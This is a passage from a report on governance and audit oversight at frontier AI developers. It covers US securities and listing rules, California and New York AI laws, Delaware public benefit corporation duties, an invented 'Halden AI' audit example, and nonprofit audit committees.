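The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to certify its annual and quarterly reports. Section 404(a) requires management to assess each year whether the controls over financial reporting work. Section 404(b) requires an attestation, which is the outside auditor's own opinion on those controls. Internal auditors often do much of management's testing, so their audit plan tends to focus more on accounting once the company is listed.

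A newly listed company may leave both section 404 reports out of its first annual report. A large developer that lists in November 2026 and closes its books each December can therefore omit them from its annual report for 2026, due in early 2027. Management's first assessment is due in early 2028, with the report for 2027. The attestation is due at the same time if the company has by then become an "accelerated" or "large accelerated" filer. A company is a large accelerated filer if outside investors hold at least $700 million of its stock and it has been filing reports for a year. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes to Overhaul the Public-Company Reporting Framework and Reform Registered Offerings* notes that non-accelerated filers are exempt from the attestation, as are emerging growth companies, a category for newly public companies with revenue below a set limit.

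In May 2026 the SEC proposed a much longer grace period. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) would require attestation only from large accelerated filers. According to Skadden's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Overhaul of the Filer Status Framework* (2026), a company of any size would have to file reports for 60 months before it could become one. The developer that listed in November 2026 would then need no attestation until early 2032, though its management would still have to make its own assessment. The proposal was still pending at the end of October 2026.

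Supporters call the proposal an on-ramp, but Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, argues that Congress designed on-ramps to be temporary and to reflect a company's size or newness. He calculates that about 81% of the domestic companies the SEC analysed would, by default, go without attestation under the proposal. His argument is particularly strong for a frontier developer, which can easily afford the audit.

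Either way, these reports cover only financial controls. An outside auditor can give a clean opinion on how the company books its revenue without asking whether anyone tested the latest model.

### Internal audit under NYSE and Nasdaq rules

Of the two main US exchanges, only the NYSE requires an internal audit function. Under Section 303A.07(c) of its manual, the function must give management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of risk management and internal control. A company may outsource the work, but not to its outside auditor (Dunshee 2026, *IPOs*). The NYSE also requires the audit committee's charter to cover the performance of internal audit and private meetings with the internal auditors. A controlling body can receive reports from an NYSE company's auditors, but it can't replace the audit committee as a recipient, even if the company qualifies for the controlled-company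 exemption.

A company that lists on the NYSE through an initial public offering has a year to set up an internal audit function, under a rule change that the SEC (2013) approved. During that year, its audit committee oversees the function's design. In August 2026 the NYSE proposed extending the deadline to five years. Companies had complained that they struggle to build an audit team while upgrading their accounting systems and adjusting to being publicly traded. The NYSE argued that new directors need time to learn the business before they design the function. It added that investors now have the protection of Sarbanes-Oxley, which came after its internal audit rule.

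The Institute of Internal Auditors, which has an obvious interest in the outcome, joined fraud examiners and risk managers in a letter opposing the proposal, according to CFO Brew's *NYSE proposal to push back internal audit timeline draws auditor opposition*. Cohn (2026) reports in *IIA urges SEC to reject NYSE audit proposal* that the Institute asked the SEC to reject the change. The SEC does not appear to have decided yet. The NYSE has a point about young companies, since an audit team assembled in a hurry may be useless. But its argument about Sarbanes-Oxley holds only for financial reporting. The Act gives directors no information on whether the company's risk management works outside the accounts, where most of the danger at an AI developer lies.

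The SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2013) records that in February 2013 Nasdaq proposed requiring every listed company to maintain an internal audit function, in terms close to the NYSE's. Many commenters worried about the effect on smaller companies, according to WilmerHale's *NASDAQ Withdraws Internal Audit Proposal*. Nasdaq withdrew the proposal a few months later and told its companies that it intended to revise and resubmit it. Thirteen years later Nasdaq still has no such rule, and the NYSE cited this as a reason to relax its own.

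A developer listed on Nasdaq can choose whether to have internal audit. If the SEC approves both proposals, a developer listed on the NYSE could go almost five years with neither an internal audit function nor an outside opinion on its financial controls. Small companies can reasonably object to the cost of a rule, but that objection hardly applies to a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

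### Sending a report outside the company

The SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") bars a public company from giving important unpublished information to selected investors without also giving it to the public. The regulation covers disclosures to brokers, fund managers and similar professionals, and to stockholders who can be expected to trade on the information. A finding that staff used a flagship model before its safety tests could well be important enough to be covered.

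Regulation FD matters much more for a foundation that owns a valuable stake and sells stock to fund its grants than for a trust whose only share carries no economic rights, because the trust has nothing to trade. The regulation does not apply to a recipient who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential, so the company should get that agreement in writing before it sends the first report.

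Insider trading law still applies despite the agreement, so the foundation may not trade on the report. The foundation could suspend its trading while it holds unpublished findings, or separate the people who read audit reports from those who manage its investments. Separation is difficult for a board of five, so Halden Foundation would probably have to sell only at fixed times, after the company had published anything important.

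Legal privilege is a harder problem, and a confidentiality agreement helps much less with it. Attorney-client privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if the communications were made for the purpose of legal advice. Most audit reports are not privileged, because auditors write them to help run the company. A report may be privileged if lawyers commissioned the work to advise the company, but the privilege never covers the underlying facts.

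A privileged document usually loses its privilege when it is shown to an outsider, even one who promises to keep it confidential. In *Pacific Pictures* (2012), the federal appeals court that covers California held that a party had lost its privilege by giving documents to prosecutors who had agreed to keep them confidential. The relevant exception covers parties who share a legal interest, such as defendants in the same lawsuit, and coordinate through their lawyers. The same court warned that wanting the same outcome is not enough to qualify.

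Courts often treat a parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary as clients of the same lawyers, so the two can share privileged documents without losing the privilege. A trust with one special share, or a nonprofit that owns only part of the company, can't count on the same treatment. Even when two bodies share privilege, neither can usually assert it against the other if they sue each other. Documents that lawyers prepare for litigation have a separate protection that is harder to lose. A company generally loses it only by showing the documents to an opponent or making it much more likely that an opponent will get them, so sharing them under a confidentiality agreement helps preserve the protection.

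Audit reports should not contain legal advice. The auditors would record what happened, when, and which control failed, and the company's lawyers would put their view of liability in a separate memo. The foundation would get the report. If it also needed the memo, lawyers for the company and the foundation could first sign a common-interest agreement that identifies the legal question they share. The company should assume that a court may one day read the report, which is a reason to write it carefully but not to withhold it. A lawyer who answers to the audit committee, not to management, should decide what is privileged.

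### The EU code of practice

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer than any of these laws to describing internal audit at an AI developer. The code is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it meets its duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it.

Commitment 8, in the code's safety and security chapter, asks signatories to assign four responsibilities for severe, large-scale risks, which the code calls systemic risks. These are overseeing how the company handles the risks, owning and managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that the company's risk assessment and mitigation are adequate. This resembles the three lines model, with a board above the three lines. The code suggests a chief audit executive or head of internal audit for the assurance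 role, supported by an internal audit function or equivalent, and by outside assurance where appropriate.

The assurance goes to the company's management body in its supervisory role, which in a US company means the board, or to "another suitable independent body" (the code's examples are a council or a board). That phrase seems wide enough to cover a controlling nonprofit or trust, or one of its committees, if it is independent of management and equipped to do the job. The code does not rank the two options or forbid a company from using both, so a European regulator could accept either of Halden's boards as the recipient. However, Delaware's oversight duty makes it risky to leave out the company's board.

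### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes its main duties on large frontier developers. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its processes. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

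SB 53 does not require internal audit or specify who receives audit reports, but a company can bind itself through its framework. If Halden AI's framework says that internal audit sends findings about broken safety commitments to the foundation, failing to send one could violate state law. The company could still change the framework, but it would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days, so the board could not cut off the foundation secretly.

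The Act also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which would probably include an internal auditor who works on model safety. A developer may not retaliate against them for reporting a serious danger or a violation of the Act to the attorney general, to federal authorities, to a person with authority over them, or to a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. An internal auditor could be that colleague, which gives some legal support to Schuett's idea of auditors as a channel for whistleblowers. The list does not include trustees or foundation directors, so an engineer who wrote directly to Halden Foundation might have no protection under SB 53. The company should therefore promise that protection in its own policy.

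Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and their responses with the company's officers and directors, except that anyone accused in a report does not receive that report. The Act does not require anyone to tell the controlling body, even if most of the company's directors are accused. Halden AI could fill that gap by having its chief audit executive send such reports to the foundation.

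New York's RAISE Act adds less than California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for incidents that pose no imminent danger to life. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them, and penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower channel and does not specify who should receive internal audit's reports. The 72-hour limit still affects the design of a reporting line, because a finding that reveals an incident can't wait for the next quarterly meeting of either board.

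## Checking a benefit corporation's public purpose

Securities law and California's SB 53 give auditors fairly definite things to check, such as a control over revenue or a safety test the company promised to run. A public benefit is much vaguer. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, and Anthropic states its benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". Auditors can't measure that, but they can check how the directors pursued it and whether the company's account of its progress is true.

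### The duty to balance

The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires a PBC to name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation. A public benefit is a positive effect, or a reduction in a negative one, on people or interests other than the stockholders as stockholders. Section 365 sets no weights for balancing that benefit against profit and the interests of the people affected, so a board could comply whether it gave up a large profit for a small gain in safety or did the opposite.

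The duty changes what directors may consider. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates this with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, but his offer was so high that Gadinis thinks refusing it would have breached their duties. If Twitter had been a PBC, its directors could have weighed the effect on the public.

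Directors meet the duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and isn't one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition excludes very little that boards would actually do, but the requirement to be informed constrains them more. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk by the chief executive and without reading the merger agreement. A PBC's directors who approved a model launch on a similar briefing might lose the section's protection.

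The consequences for directors would probably be mild. Unless a director has a conflict of interest, failing to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty, except where the certificate says it does. A company can therefore usually protect its directors from damages for careless balancing. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict, which matters at AI developers, where directors' holdings may be very valuable.

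### Who can sue

The people a PBC is meant to benefit can't sue over how its directors balance competing interests, because the directors owe them no duty under section 365. Only stockholders can sue, and section 367 requires them to hold, alone or together, at least 2% of the outstanding shares. At a listed company, the threshold is the lesser of 2% and stock with a market value of $2 million, so the $2 million threshold applies at any company worth more than $100 million.

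Before an AI developer worth $1 trillion lists its stock, hardly anyone could sue, because a plaintiff would need 2% of the shares, worth about $20 billion. After listing, a plaintiff needs only about $2 million in shares. More people then have a reason to ask a court for the board's records, including any audit report that the directors used.

Under this rule, a trust that holds a single share with no economic rights probably can't bring the case alone, even though it can replace directors, because that share is far below 2% of the total and has no obvious market value. A foundation with a large stake, like the invented Halden Foundation, can do both. Anthropic thought the PBC form inadequate because it lets directors balance public interests against profit but makes them accountable only to stockholders. It created its trust partly for that reason.

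### What a PBC has to report

Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. It must set out the board's objectives for promoting the public benefit and the interests of those affected, the standards the board has adopted to measure progress, objective facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. The board therefore judges the company against objectives and standards it chose itself. The company does not have to publish the statement or have anyone outside verify it.

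A PBC's certificate or bylaws can go beyond the law by requiring more frequent statements, publication, an outside standard or periodic third-party certification. A controlling body that elects the directors is in a good position to ask for these requirements. It is also a stockholder, so the law already makes it one of the statement's intended readers, which is a good reason to send it the auditors' findings on whether the statement is accurate.

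Many other states have followed the Model Benefit Corporation Legislation, which the nonprofit B Lab promoted. *Rising to Their Full Potential* (Horton, 2019) counted 33 states and the District of Columbia that allowed some kind of benefit corporation by 2019. The model law calls for an annual public report that assesses the company's overall social and environmental performance against a third-party standard, a set of measures written by another organisation. Under the Arizona Legislature's *Preparation of annual benefit report*, a company must apply the standard in the same way each year or explain why it did not. It must also disclose connections between its directors, officers and large shareholders and the organisation that wrote the standard.

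The model law also requires listed companies to have a benefit director and allows other companies to have one. The benefit director is an independent board member who gives a yearly opinion on whether the company pursued its public benefit and whether its directors and officers considered the interests they were supposed to consider. The benefit director must also describe any failure to do so. Rhode Island's statute, reproduced in Trellis' *Preparation of annual benefit report*, requires the annual report to name the benefit director and include the opinion.

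Even this stricter model does not require an audit. Pennsylvania's version, which Counsel Stack reproduces, expressly exempts the assessment from audit or certification by the organisation that provides the standard. A benefit director with no staff would have to rely on information from managers, much as non-executive directors do in Schuett's argument. Internal audit could give that director independent evidence.

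A Delaware board could appoint someone to a similar role by resolution, but the statute does not require it to. The federal rules for audit committees concern accounting and the outside auditor, so they don't assign the job either. At a listed Delaware PBC such as Veeva, Lemonade or Warby Parker, the board decides whether any committee checks the benefit statement. Anyone judging such a company should look for the words "public benefit" in the charters of its audit and governance committees. If neither charter mentions it, the chief audit executive has no obvious person to report a finding to.

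### How well companies report

*An Early Report on Benefit Reports* (2015), by J. Haskell Murray, a business law professor at Belmont University, found that fewer than one in ten of the early benefit corporations it examined had published the report required by law. Many were tiny firms that may not have known about the requirement. But their states had made transparency the main safeguard of the new corporate form, and hardly anybody was enforcing the reporting requirement.

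Research since then has mostly examined the reports that companies do write. The Center for Industry Self-Regulation's *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) describes Lucas's computer-aided text analysis, which found that companies certified by B Lab wrote the most extensive reports, followed by uncertified companies that mentioned B Lab, and then by the rest. Lucas warned that without private oversight like B Lab's, becoming a benefit corporation could turn into empty virtue signalling.

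Length is a poor measure of a report's quality, and *Mandatory ambiguity* (2026) uses a better one. It covers every mandatory report that Minnesota's benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2024. The researchers used human judgements to build a quality scale with five dimensions, then had a language model score each report against it. They conclude that B Lab certification makes reports both longer and better. Some of that difference may come from which companies seek certification, since a firm that pays for an outside assessment was probably already measuring its effects.

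Benefit corporations in Italy must publish an impact report alongside their accounts. Esposito, Marrone and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring drivers and factors of benefit impact reports quality*, analysed the reports of 132 of these companies and found that larger ones tended to write better reports, which suggests that resources matter too. The companies Rocca (2025) studied in *Benefit Corporations* regarded accounting for public benefit as vague, inconsistent and open to cherry-picking. Rocca wants standard rules and stronger oversight.

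These companies are mostly small and none of them builds frontier AI, so the results apply only loosely to developers that do. A developer with thousands of staff has the resources to write a good report, but it also has far more to gain from a flattering one, and a long, well-designed report can still be selective. The studies score what the reports contain, but checking whether the figures are right takes someone with access to the company's records.

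### What internal audit can test

Auditors should leave the balance itself to the directors. If the chief audit executive told the board that it had given too much weight to revenue and too little to safety, the directors could fairly reply that the law gives that judgement to them. An auditor who helped decide the balance also could not audit it independently later.

Auditors can draw better criteria from the conditions in section 365. An informed board needs to know who stands to gain or lose, so the auditors can check whether anyone identified those people before the decision. Harm to people who are neither customers nor investors is the easiest to miss, because nobody in the meeting represents them.

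Auditors can then trace each important claim in the board's papers to a test result or other record, and look for relevant results that management left out. They can also check whether the directors or the people who wrote the papers have conflicts of interest.

Auditors should test separately whether staff disagreement reaches the board, because summaries for directors tend to omit it. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes three channels for staff with safety concerns: an emergency alert system, a general forum, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its safety policy. An auditor at a company with similar channels could list the concerns staff raised about a model and check which ones the directors heard, regardless of what they then decided.

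Stated measures are what auditors are most used to checking. The law firm Cooley advises in Cooley GO's *PBC Reporting* that a benefit report must be objective and accurate. Auditors can recalculate a figure, check its source and ask whether its definition has changed since the last report.

Changed definitions are a current concern at AI developers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic used to apply its threshold for novel weapons to AI that could "significantly help" people seeking to make them, but now applies it to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. In its risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant help, but finds that they don't meet the new threshold. The new wording may well be a better guide to danger, but an auditor would want to know who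 approved it, whether those people had already seen the models' results, and whether the directors saw how the models scored under both versions.

### A worked example: releasing a model

Suppose Halden AI is a PBC whose certificate gives its purpose as developing AI safely for the public's benefit. It has built a model that is unusually good at finding security flaws in software, and a rival has just launched a similar one. On 12 March, the board votes to release the model on 20 March, and in April the auditors review the decision.

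The auditors ask for the papers and minutes from the meeting, earlier drafts of the papers, the raw test results, the safety team's messages about the release, and the terms of executives' bonuses. The drafts are useful because a deleted paragraph can be more informative than the final text.

| Test | What the auditors compare | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| Did the company identify the people affected? | The board paper and the safety team's own list | The paper covers customers and investors but omits the volunteers who maintain open-source software and would have to fix the flaws |
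| Was the evidence complete? | The paper's claims and the raw test results | The paper claims that the model refuses 99% of harmful requests, which is true only of requests in English |
| Did objections reach the board? | Staff messages, drafts and the final paper | Two engineers asked for a 60-day delay, and an executive deleted their objection from the second draft |
| Was the decision disinterested? | Bonus terms and the record of the vote | The chief executive, who voted, earns a bonus if the launch happens by 31 March |
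| Are the published measures accurate? | The draft benefit statement and the log of flaws | The statement credits the model with 5,000 fixed flaws, but developers have fixed only 1,900 of the 5,000 it reported |

The second finding concerns the 99% refusal rate in the board paper, which was accurate for English requests but gave the directors the wrong idea of the risk. The safety team tried 1,000 harmful requests in English, and the model refused 990. It refused only 164 of 200 (82%) in other languages, so a harmful request in another language was 18 times as likely to succeed.

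The auditors conclude that the board decided without important information that management had, but not that the release was wrong. With the full facts, the directors might still have released the model on 20 March, perhaps because the rival's product had already exposed most of the same flaws. The chief executive's vote was one of seven and may not have changed the outcome, but the other directors should have known about the bonus.

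The audit committee can now ask the board to reconsider the decision, restrict the model in other languages in the meantime, and correct the benefit statement before it goes out. The finding about the chief executive concerns a director, so under Halden's arrangement it also goes to the foundation. The other findings should go to the foundation too, not least because it is a stockholder and was about to receive a statement with a false number.

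A company could do well in this kind of audit by listing every affected group and recording every objection, and still release something dangerous. The auditors can partly make up for this weakness by returning six months later to compare what the board expected with what happened. If the company's forecasts of harm are always too low, the auditors can fault its judgement without having to decide what the right balance of interests was.

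Managers may also worry that a written record of dissent will help a future plaintiff. It might, but if the record shows that the directors heard the objection and gave reasons for overruling it, it is good evidence that they were informed. It would look much worse in court if someone had deleted the objection from a draft.

The review came too late to affect the launch. Reviewing every release beforehand would slow the company down and involve the auditors in the launch decision. The auditors could instead check the facts in the board papers for a few of the riskiest releases before the vote, without recommending whether to launch.

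### Anthropic's Public Benefit Report

Readers can apply these tests to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish such a report every year, while Delaware law requires one only every two years and doesn't require it to be public. In the foreword, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, promises a definition of success and concrete proof of progress, and says she would not expect anyone to take that progress on faith.

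The report measures the company against five goals, which it calls pillars. The first, as worded in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, a web page that accompanies the report, is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The others are that AI safety becomes a universal practice backed by law, AI strengthens democracy and global stability, AI expands prosperity, and everyone shares AI's benefits. These goals describe the state of the world more than the company's actions. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic controls some of the outcomes directly and can achieve others only with partners. If democracy grew stronger or weaker next year, for example, it would be very hard to work out how much of the change was due to Anthropic.

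The foreword's figures are more concrete, and an auditor could examine them in detail. It reports that security teams using Claude found more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software before attackers could exploit them. An auditor would ask who rated the flaws as serious, how many were duplicates, how many have been fixed, and how anyone knows that attackers had not found them first. The foreword also reports that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of "up to a full day". This compares the new time with the longest old one, so the auditor would want the old average.

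In Burkina Faso, clinic data that Claude helped to organise showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. This is evidence that Claude helped to reveal a problem, but any benefit to the women depends on what the clinics do next.

Anthropic assessed itself, presenting the five pillars under the heading "Our assessment", and the table of contents lists no statement of assurance from internal audit or an outside firm. The experts Ortutay cites make a related criticism of the company's governance as a whole. They think it leaves Anthropic wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, doubts that people inside what she calls the Silicon Valley bubble would ask the right questions.

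The Long-Term Benefit Trust provides a closing commentary. Delaware law doesn't require trustees to comment in public, and doing so puts their names next to the company's claims. The commentary gives readers a view from people with no financial stake in the company, but it isn't assurance unless somebody has tested the evidence. Its value depends on whether the trustees could check the figures or had only management's draft. The trust can demand an outside review of Anthropic's separate risk reports, though it had not done so when The Next Web wrote about them. An internal audit report on the public benefit figures, sent to the trustees before they wrote their commentary, would cost less than an outside review and give them something to rely on.

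Some of Anthropic's promises would be much easier to audit than the pillars. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. Anthropic also promised that the fund's shares would not pay for lobbying or political giving. Auditors can check the transfer, the baseline and the payments. They have particular reason to do so because the fund is a company wholly owned by Anthropic and lacks the outside supervision a separate charity would have.

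### Changing or dropping the purpose

A company can reword its public benefit. Willison (2026) compared copies of Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and found that in 2021 its purpose was to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit instead. Auditors should record which version applied when the board made a decision, even though this change looks harmless and arguably better suits a company worried about catastrophe.

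A Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can also become an ordinary corporation through a simple charter amendment, as the law professor Jens Dammann explains in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), a summary of his own research for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Delaware once required a two-thirds vote of the stockholders for this change, but the legislature removed the requirement in 2020. A company can still put stronger protection in its certificate of incorporation. Dammann adds that investor pressure can make a company abandon its social goals in practice while it keeps the PBC label.

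xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, shows that a frontier developer may really do this. It was a Nevada benefit corporation when it began in 2023 and had dropped the status by May 2024, as CNBC reported in August 2025. More than a year had passed, and Musk had spent part of it in court accusing OpenAI of betraying its mission.

A controlling body with enough votes can make such a change harder. Halden AI's board could not drop the status without the approval of the foundation, which owns all the voting stock. The company also could not remove the foundation by merging with it, because section 363 bars a nonprofit corporation without stock from merging with a PBC. A trust whose share carries votes only for directors cannot vote down a change unless the certificate gives it that right, so its trustees would need to hear about a proposed change before the board approved it.

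## How nonprofits with for-profit subsidiaries arrange audit oversight

Universities, charities and industrial foundations owned companies long before any nonprofit owned an AI developer, so Halden Foundation could look to them for ways to oversee a company's auditors. Charity law would be of little help, because California and New York regulate how a charity oversees the outside audit of its accounts but leave internal audit to the charity's board.

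### California's audit committee rule

California passed its Nonprofit Integrity Act in 2004, two years after Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley. *California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004*, a guide by the law firm Adler & Colvin, describes the Act as partly a counterpart to the federal law. The audit rules, in California Government Code *Section 12586* (2011), apply to charities that must report to the state attorney general and have gross revenue of at least $2 million in a year. Government grants don't count towards the $2 million if the charity must account to the government for the money. The rules matter to the OpenAI Foundation because it must report to the attorney general.

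A charity above the threshold must have an independent accountant audit its annual financial statements and make them public within nine months of the end of the year. If the charity is a corporation rather than a charitable trust, its board must also appoint an audit committee.

No member of the charity's staff, including the chief executive and the chief financial officer, may sit on the audit committee. Members can't have a material financial interest in any entity that does business with the charity, or receive more for their work than directors receive for serving on the board. If the charity has a finance committee, its members must make up less than half of the audit committee and can't chair it.

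The audit committee may include people who are not directors, which Delaware does not allow on a company's board committees. But *California Corporations Code section 5212* lets only directors sit on a committee that exercises the board's authority. This is consistent with the audit committee's main job, which is to recommend that the board hire or dismiss an outside auditor. It also meets the auditor, decides whether to accept the audit, and approves any other work the audit firm does for the charity.

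The rule has two gaps where a charity owns a company. The threshold depends on the charity's own revenue. Suppose Halden Foundation, a California charity, receives $600,000 a year in donations and takes no dividends from Halden AI. The foundation would not need an audit committee even if Halden AI earned $10 billion. It would probably cross the threshold only when it sold some of its Halden AI stock or the company began to pay the foundation.

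The ban on staff also leaves a gap. Halden AI's chief executive works for a different corporation, so the ban might not keep that person off the foundation's audit committee. The rule on financial interests might, if the chief executive held Halden AI stock and the company did business with the foundation. A foundation that controls a company should use its own bylaws to bar the company's staff from the committee as well.

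Some of the largest nonprofits are exempt from the rule. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law explains in *California's Nonprofit Integrity Act of 2004* that hospitals, cemeteries and religious organisations don't have to report to the attorney general, so they need neither the audit nor the committee.

### New York's audit oversight rule

New York Executive Law's *Reports by registered charitable organizations* sets a lower threshold, requiring a registered charity that receives more than $1 million in a year to file financial statements with an independent accountant's audit report. A charity that receives between $250,000 and $1 million needs only an accountant's review, which is less thorough, though the attorney general can then demand a full audit.

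The *Audit oversight* section of New York's Not-for-Profit Corporation Law lets the board oversee the audit itself or appoint an audit committee made up solely of independent directors. If the board oversees the audit itself, only its independent directors may take part in the discussion and the vote. They may ask an executive with an interest in the matter to present background or answer questions, but only before they start deliberating.

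The directors hire the outside auditor each year and review the results with them. At charities with revenue above $1 million, directors must also review the audit's scope before it begins and, afterwards, ask about serious weaknesses in internal controls, any limits on the auditor's access to information, and significant disagreements with management. Lawmakers meant these extra duties for larger charities, but nearly every charity that needs an audit now has them. The revenue threshold for requiring an audit rose from $500,000 in 2013 to $750,000 in 2017 and $1 million in 2021, the same level that triggers the extra duties (Lawyers Alliance for New York, 2022).

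A parent's board or audit committee may perform the duties under the section for corporations that it controls, and independent directors of those corporations may join the parent's committee. A for-profit subsidiary has no duties under the section, so the parent has none to take over. The section neither requires nor prohibits a group committee that also oversees the subsidiary's audits.

Many foundations incorporate in Delaware, and lawyers have disagreed about whether New York's audit oversight rule applies to them. Lawyers Alliance for New York's *Nonprofit Revitalization Act FAQs* advises that the audit thresholds apply to any charity registered in New York, but that the Act's other provisions do not apply to charities incorporated elsewhere. The law firm Patterson Belknap's *Attorney General Issues Audit Committee Guidance* (2015) applies the oversight rule to all charities above the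 threshold that must register to ask for donations in the state. A foundation with the money to control an AI developer can easily follow the stricter reading and avoid the dispute.

### No duty to have internal audit

Neither state requires a charity to have internal auditors or specifies whom they should report to if it does. New York comes closest, by requiring directors to discuss weaknesses in internal controls that the outside auditor noticed while checking the accounts. A charity could comply with both states' laws even if its subsidiary released models without testing them.

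In the California Government Code's *Internal Audits* (2007), which covers state agencies, lawmakers declared that internal auditors' independence, and the delivery of their findings to the right level of government, were critical to safeguarding public money and trust. *Government Code section 13886* requires the governing body of any state agency that performs or reviews internal audits to set up an audit committee. This reasoning would apply just as well to a large charity.

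The accounting profession expects more of charities than the law does. *Not-for-Profit Audit Committee* (2026), from the accountants' professional body AICPA & CIMA, treats overseeing internal audit as a continuing responsibility of a nonprofit's audit committee, which should make sure that internal audit is "positioned, resourced, and empowered" to work. This applies whether the auditors are employees, an outside firm or both.

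### How many nonprofits have an audit committee

The largest survey dates from 2005, when the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, sent questionnaires to a random sample of US public charities and received 5,115 responses (a 41% response rate). According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A New Report Sheds Light on Nonprofit-Accountability Practices* (2006), only 20% had a separate audit committee, ranging from 15% of charities that spent less than $100,000 a year to 58% of those that spent more than $40 million. Of the charities without a committee, 51% thought it would be at least somewhat difficult to comply with a law requiring one.

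A year earlier, a survey by the accounting firm Grant Thornton had put the share at 77%, according to Accounting Today's *Most Nonprofits Have an Audit Committee, and Yet* (2004), most likely because Grant Thornton heard from larger organisations. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Board Study Slanted Too Much Toward Smaller Charities* (2007), the finance expert Dan Prives objects that nearly 85% of the Urban Institute's respondents spent less than $2 million a year. He is right that the 20% figure reveals little about big nonprofits, but the Urban Institute survey also reports its results by size, and the 58% figure is the relevant one for organisations similar to a developer's parent.

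Vermeer et al. (2006) surveyed 118 nonprofit finance chiefs for *The Composition of Nonprofit Audit Committees* and found that 36% of the organisations had audit committees that were not completely independent.

*Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007), the full report on the Urban Institute survey, found that charities whose chief executive was a voting board member were less likely to have an outside audit, a whistleblower policy or a conflict-of-interest policy. Their boards were also less active in financial oversight. Boards that recruited friends of existing members were less active in every role except fundraising. These are correlations from questionnaires that chief executives filled in, so they can't show that a voting chief executive makes a board passive. They still fit Schuett's worry about directors who depend on executives for information, and chief executives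 seem unlikely to exaggerate this problem.

The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* surveyed heads of internal audit between October and December 2025. Of those at nonprofits, 79% reported functionally to an audit committee, board or similar body, compared with 95% at listed companies. Only 34 respondents worked for nonprofits, about half of them in education and a quarter in health care, so the 79% is about 27 people. The survey reached only organisations that had a head of internal audit, so it doesn't show how many nonprofits lack one.

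A third of the nonprofit auditors in the survey had their budget cut in the past year, while 15% had an increase. Besides running internal audit, 59% were responsible for fraud investigations, 38% for the ethics or whistleblower programme and 35% for risk management. The IIA allows heads of internal audit to take on risk management only with safeguards. A foundation that copied the typical nonprofit arrangement would therefore have a thinly resourced audit function whose head also did second-line work.

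### One audit committee for a whole university

The University of California has had to solve a similar problem on a large scale, though the charity rules don't bind it because it is a public institution. Its ten campuses and several hospitals each have their own managers but share one governing board, the Regents. A single committee of the Regents oversees compliance and audit for all of them.

The Regents approve the appointment and dismissal of one chief compliance and audit officer for the whole university. Each campus has its own audit director, who deals with the chancellor on everyday matters and reports to the central officer on audit. Under the university's internal audit charter, a chancellor can't appoint or dismiss that director without agreement from outside the campus. The central officer reports important results from the campuses to the Regents, so a chancellor can't keep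 an unwelcome finding within the campus.

This arrangement gives the local auditor daily access to the people who run the campus, but prevents a chancellor from replacing the auditor with someone more agreeable. Its weakness is that one person leads both compliance and audit. If the compliance programme fails, the auditors who should discover the failure work for the programme's own head, so an outside reviewer would have to investigate instead.

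Harvard has a different problem because it has two governing boards. The smaller one, the Corporation, manages the university. The alumni elect the other, the Board of Overseers, which must consent to some of the Corporation's decisions. Harvard's audit committee, the Joint Committee on Inspection, draws its members from both boards and resembles the intermediary in Bernheim and Whinston's model. But Harvard's boards belong to one legal institution, while Halden's belong to separate corporations, so a joint committee at Halden would run into Delaware's limits on committee membership.

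### Mozilla and full ownership

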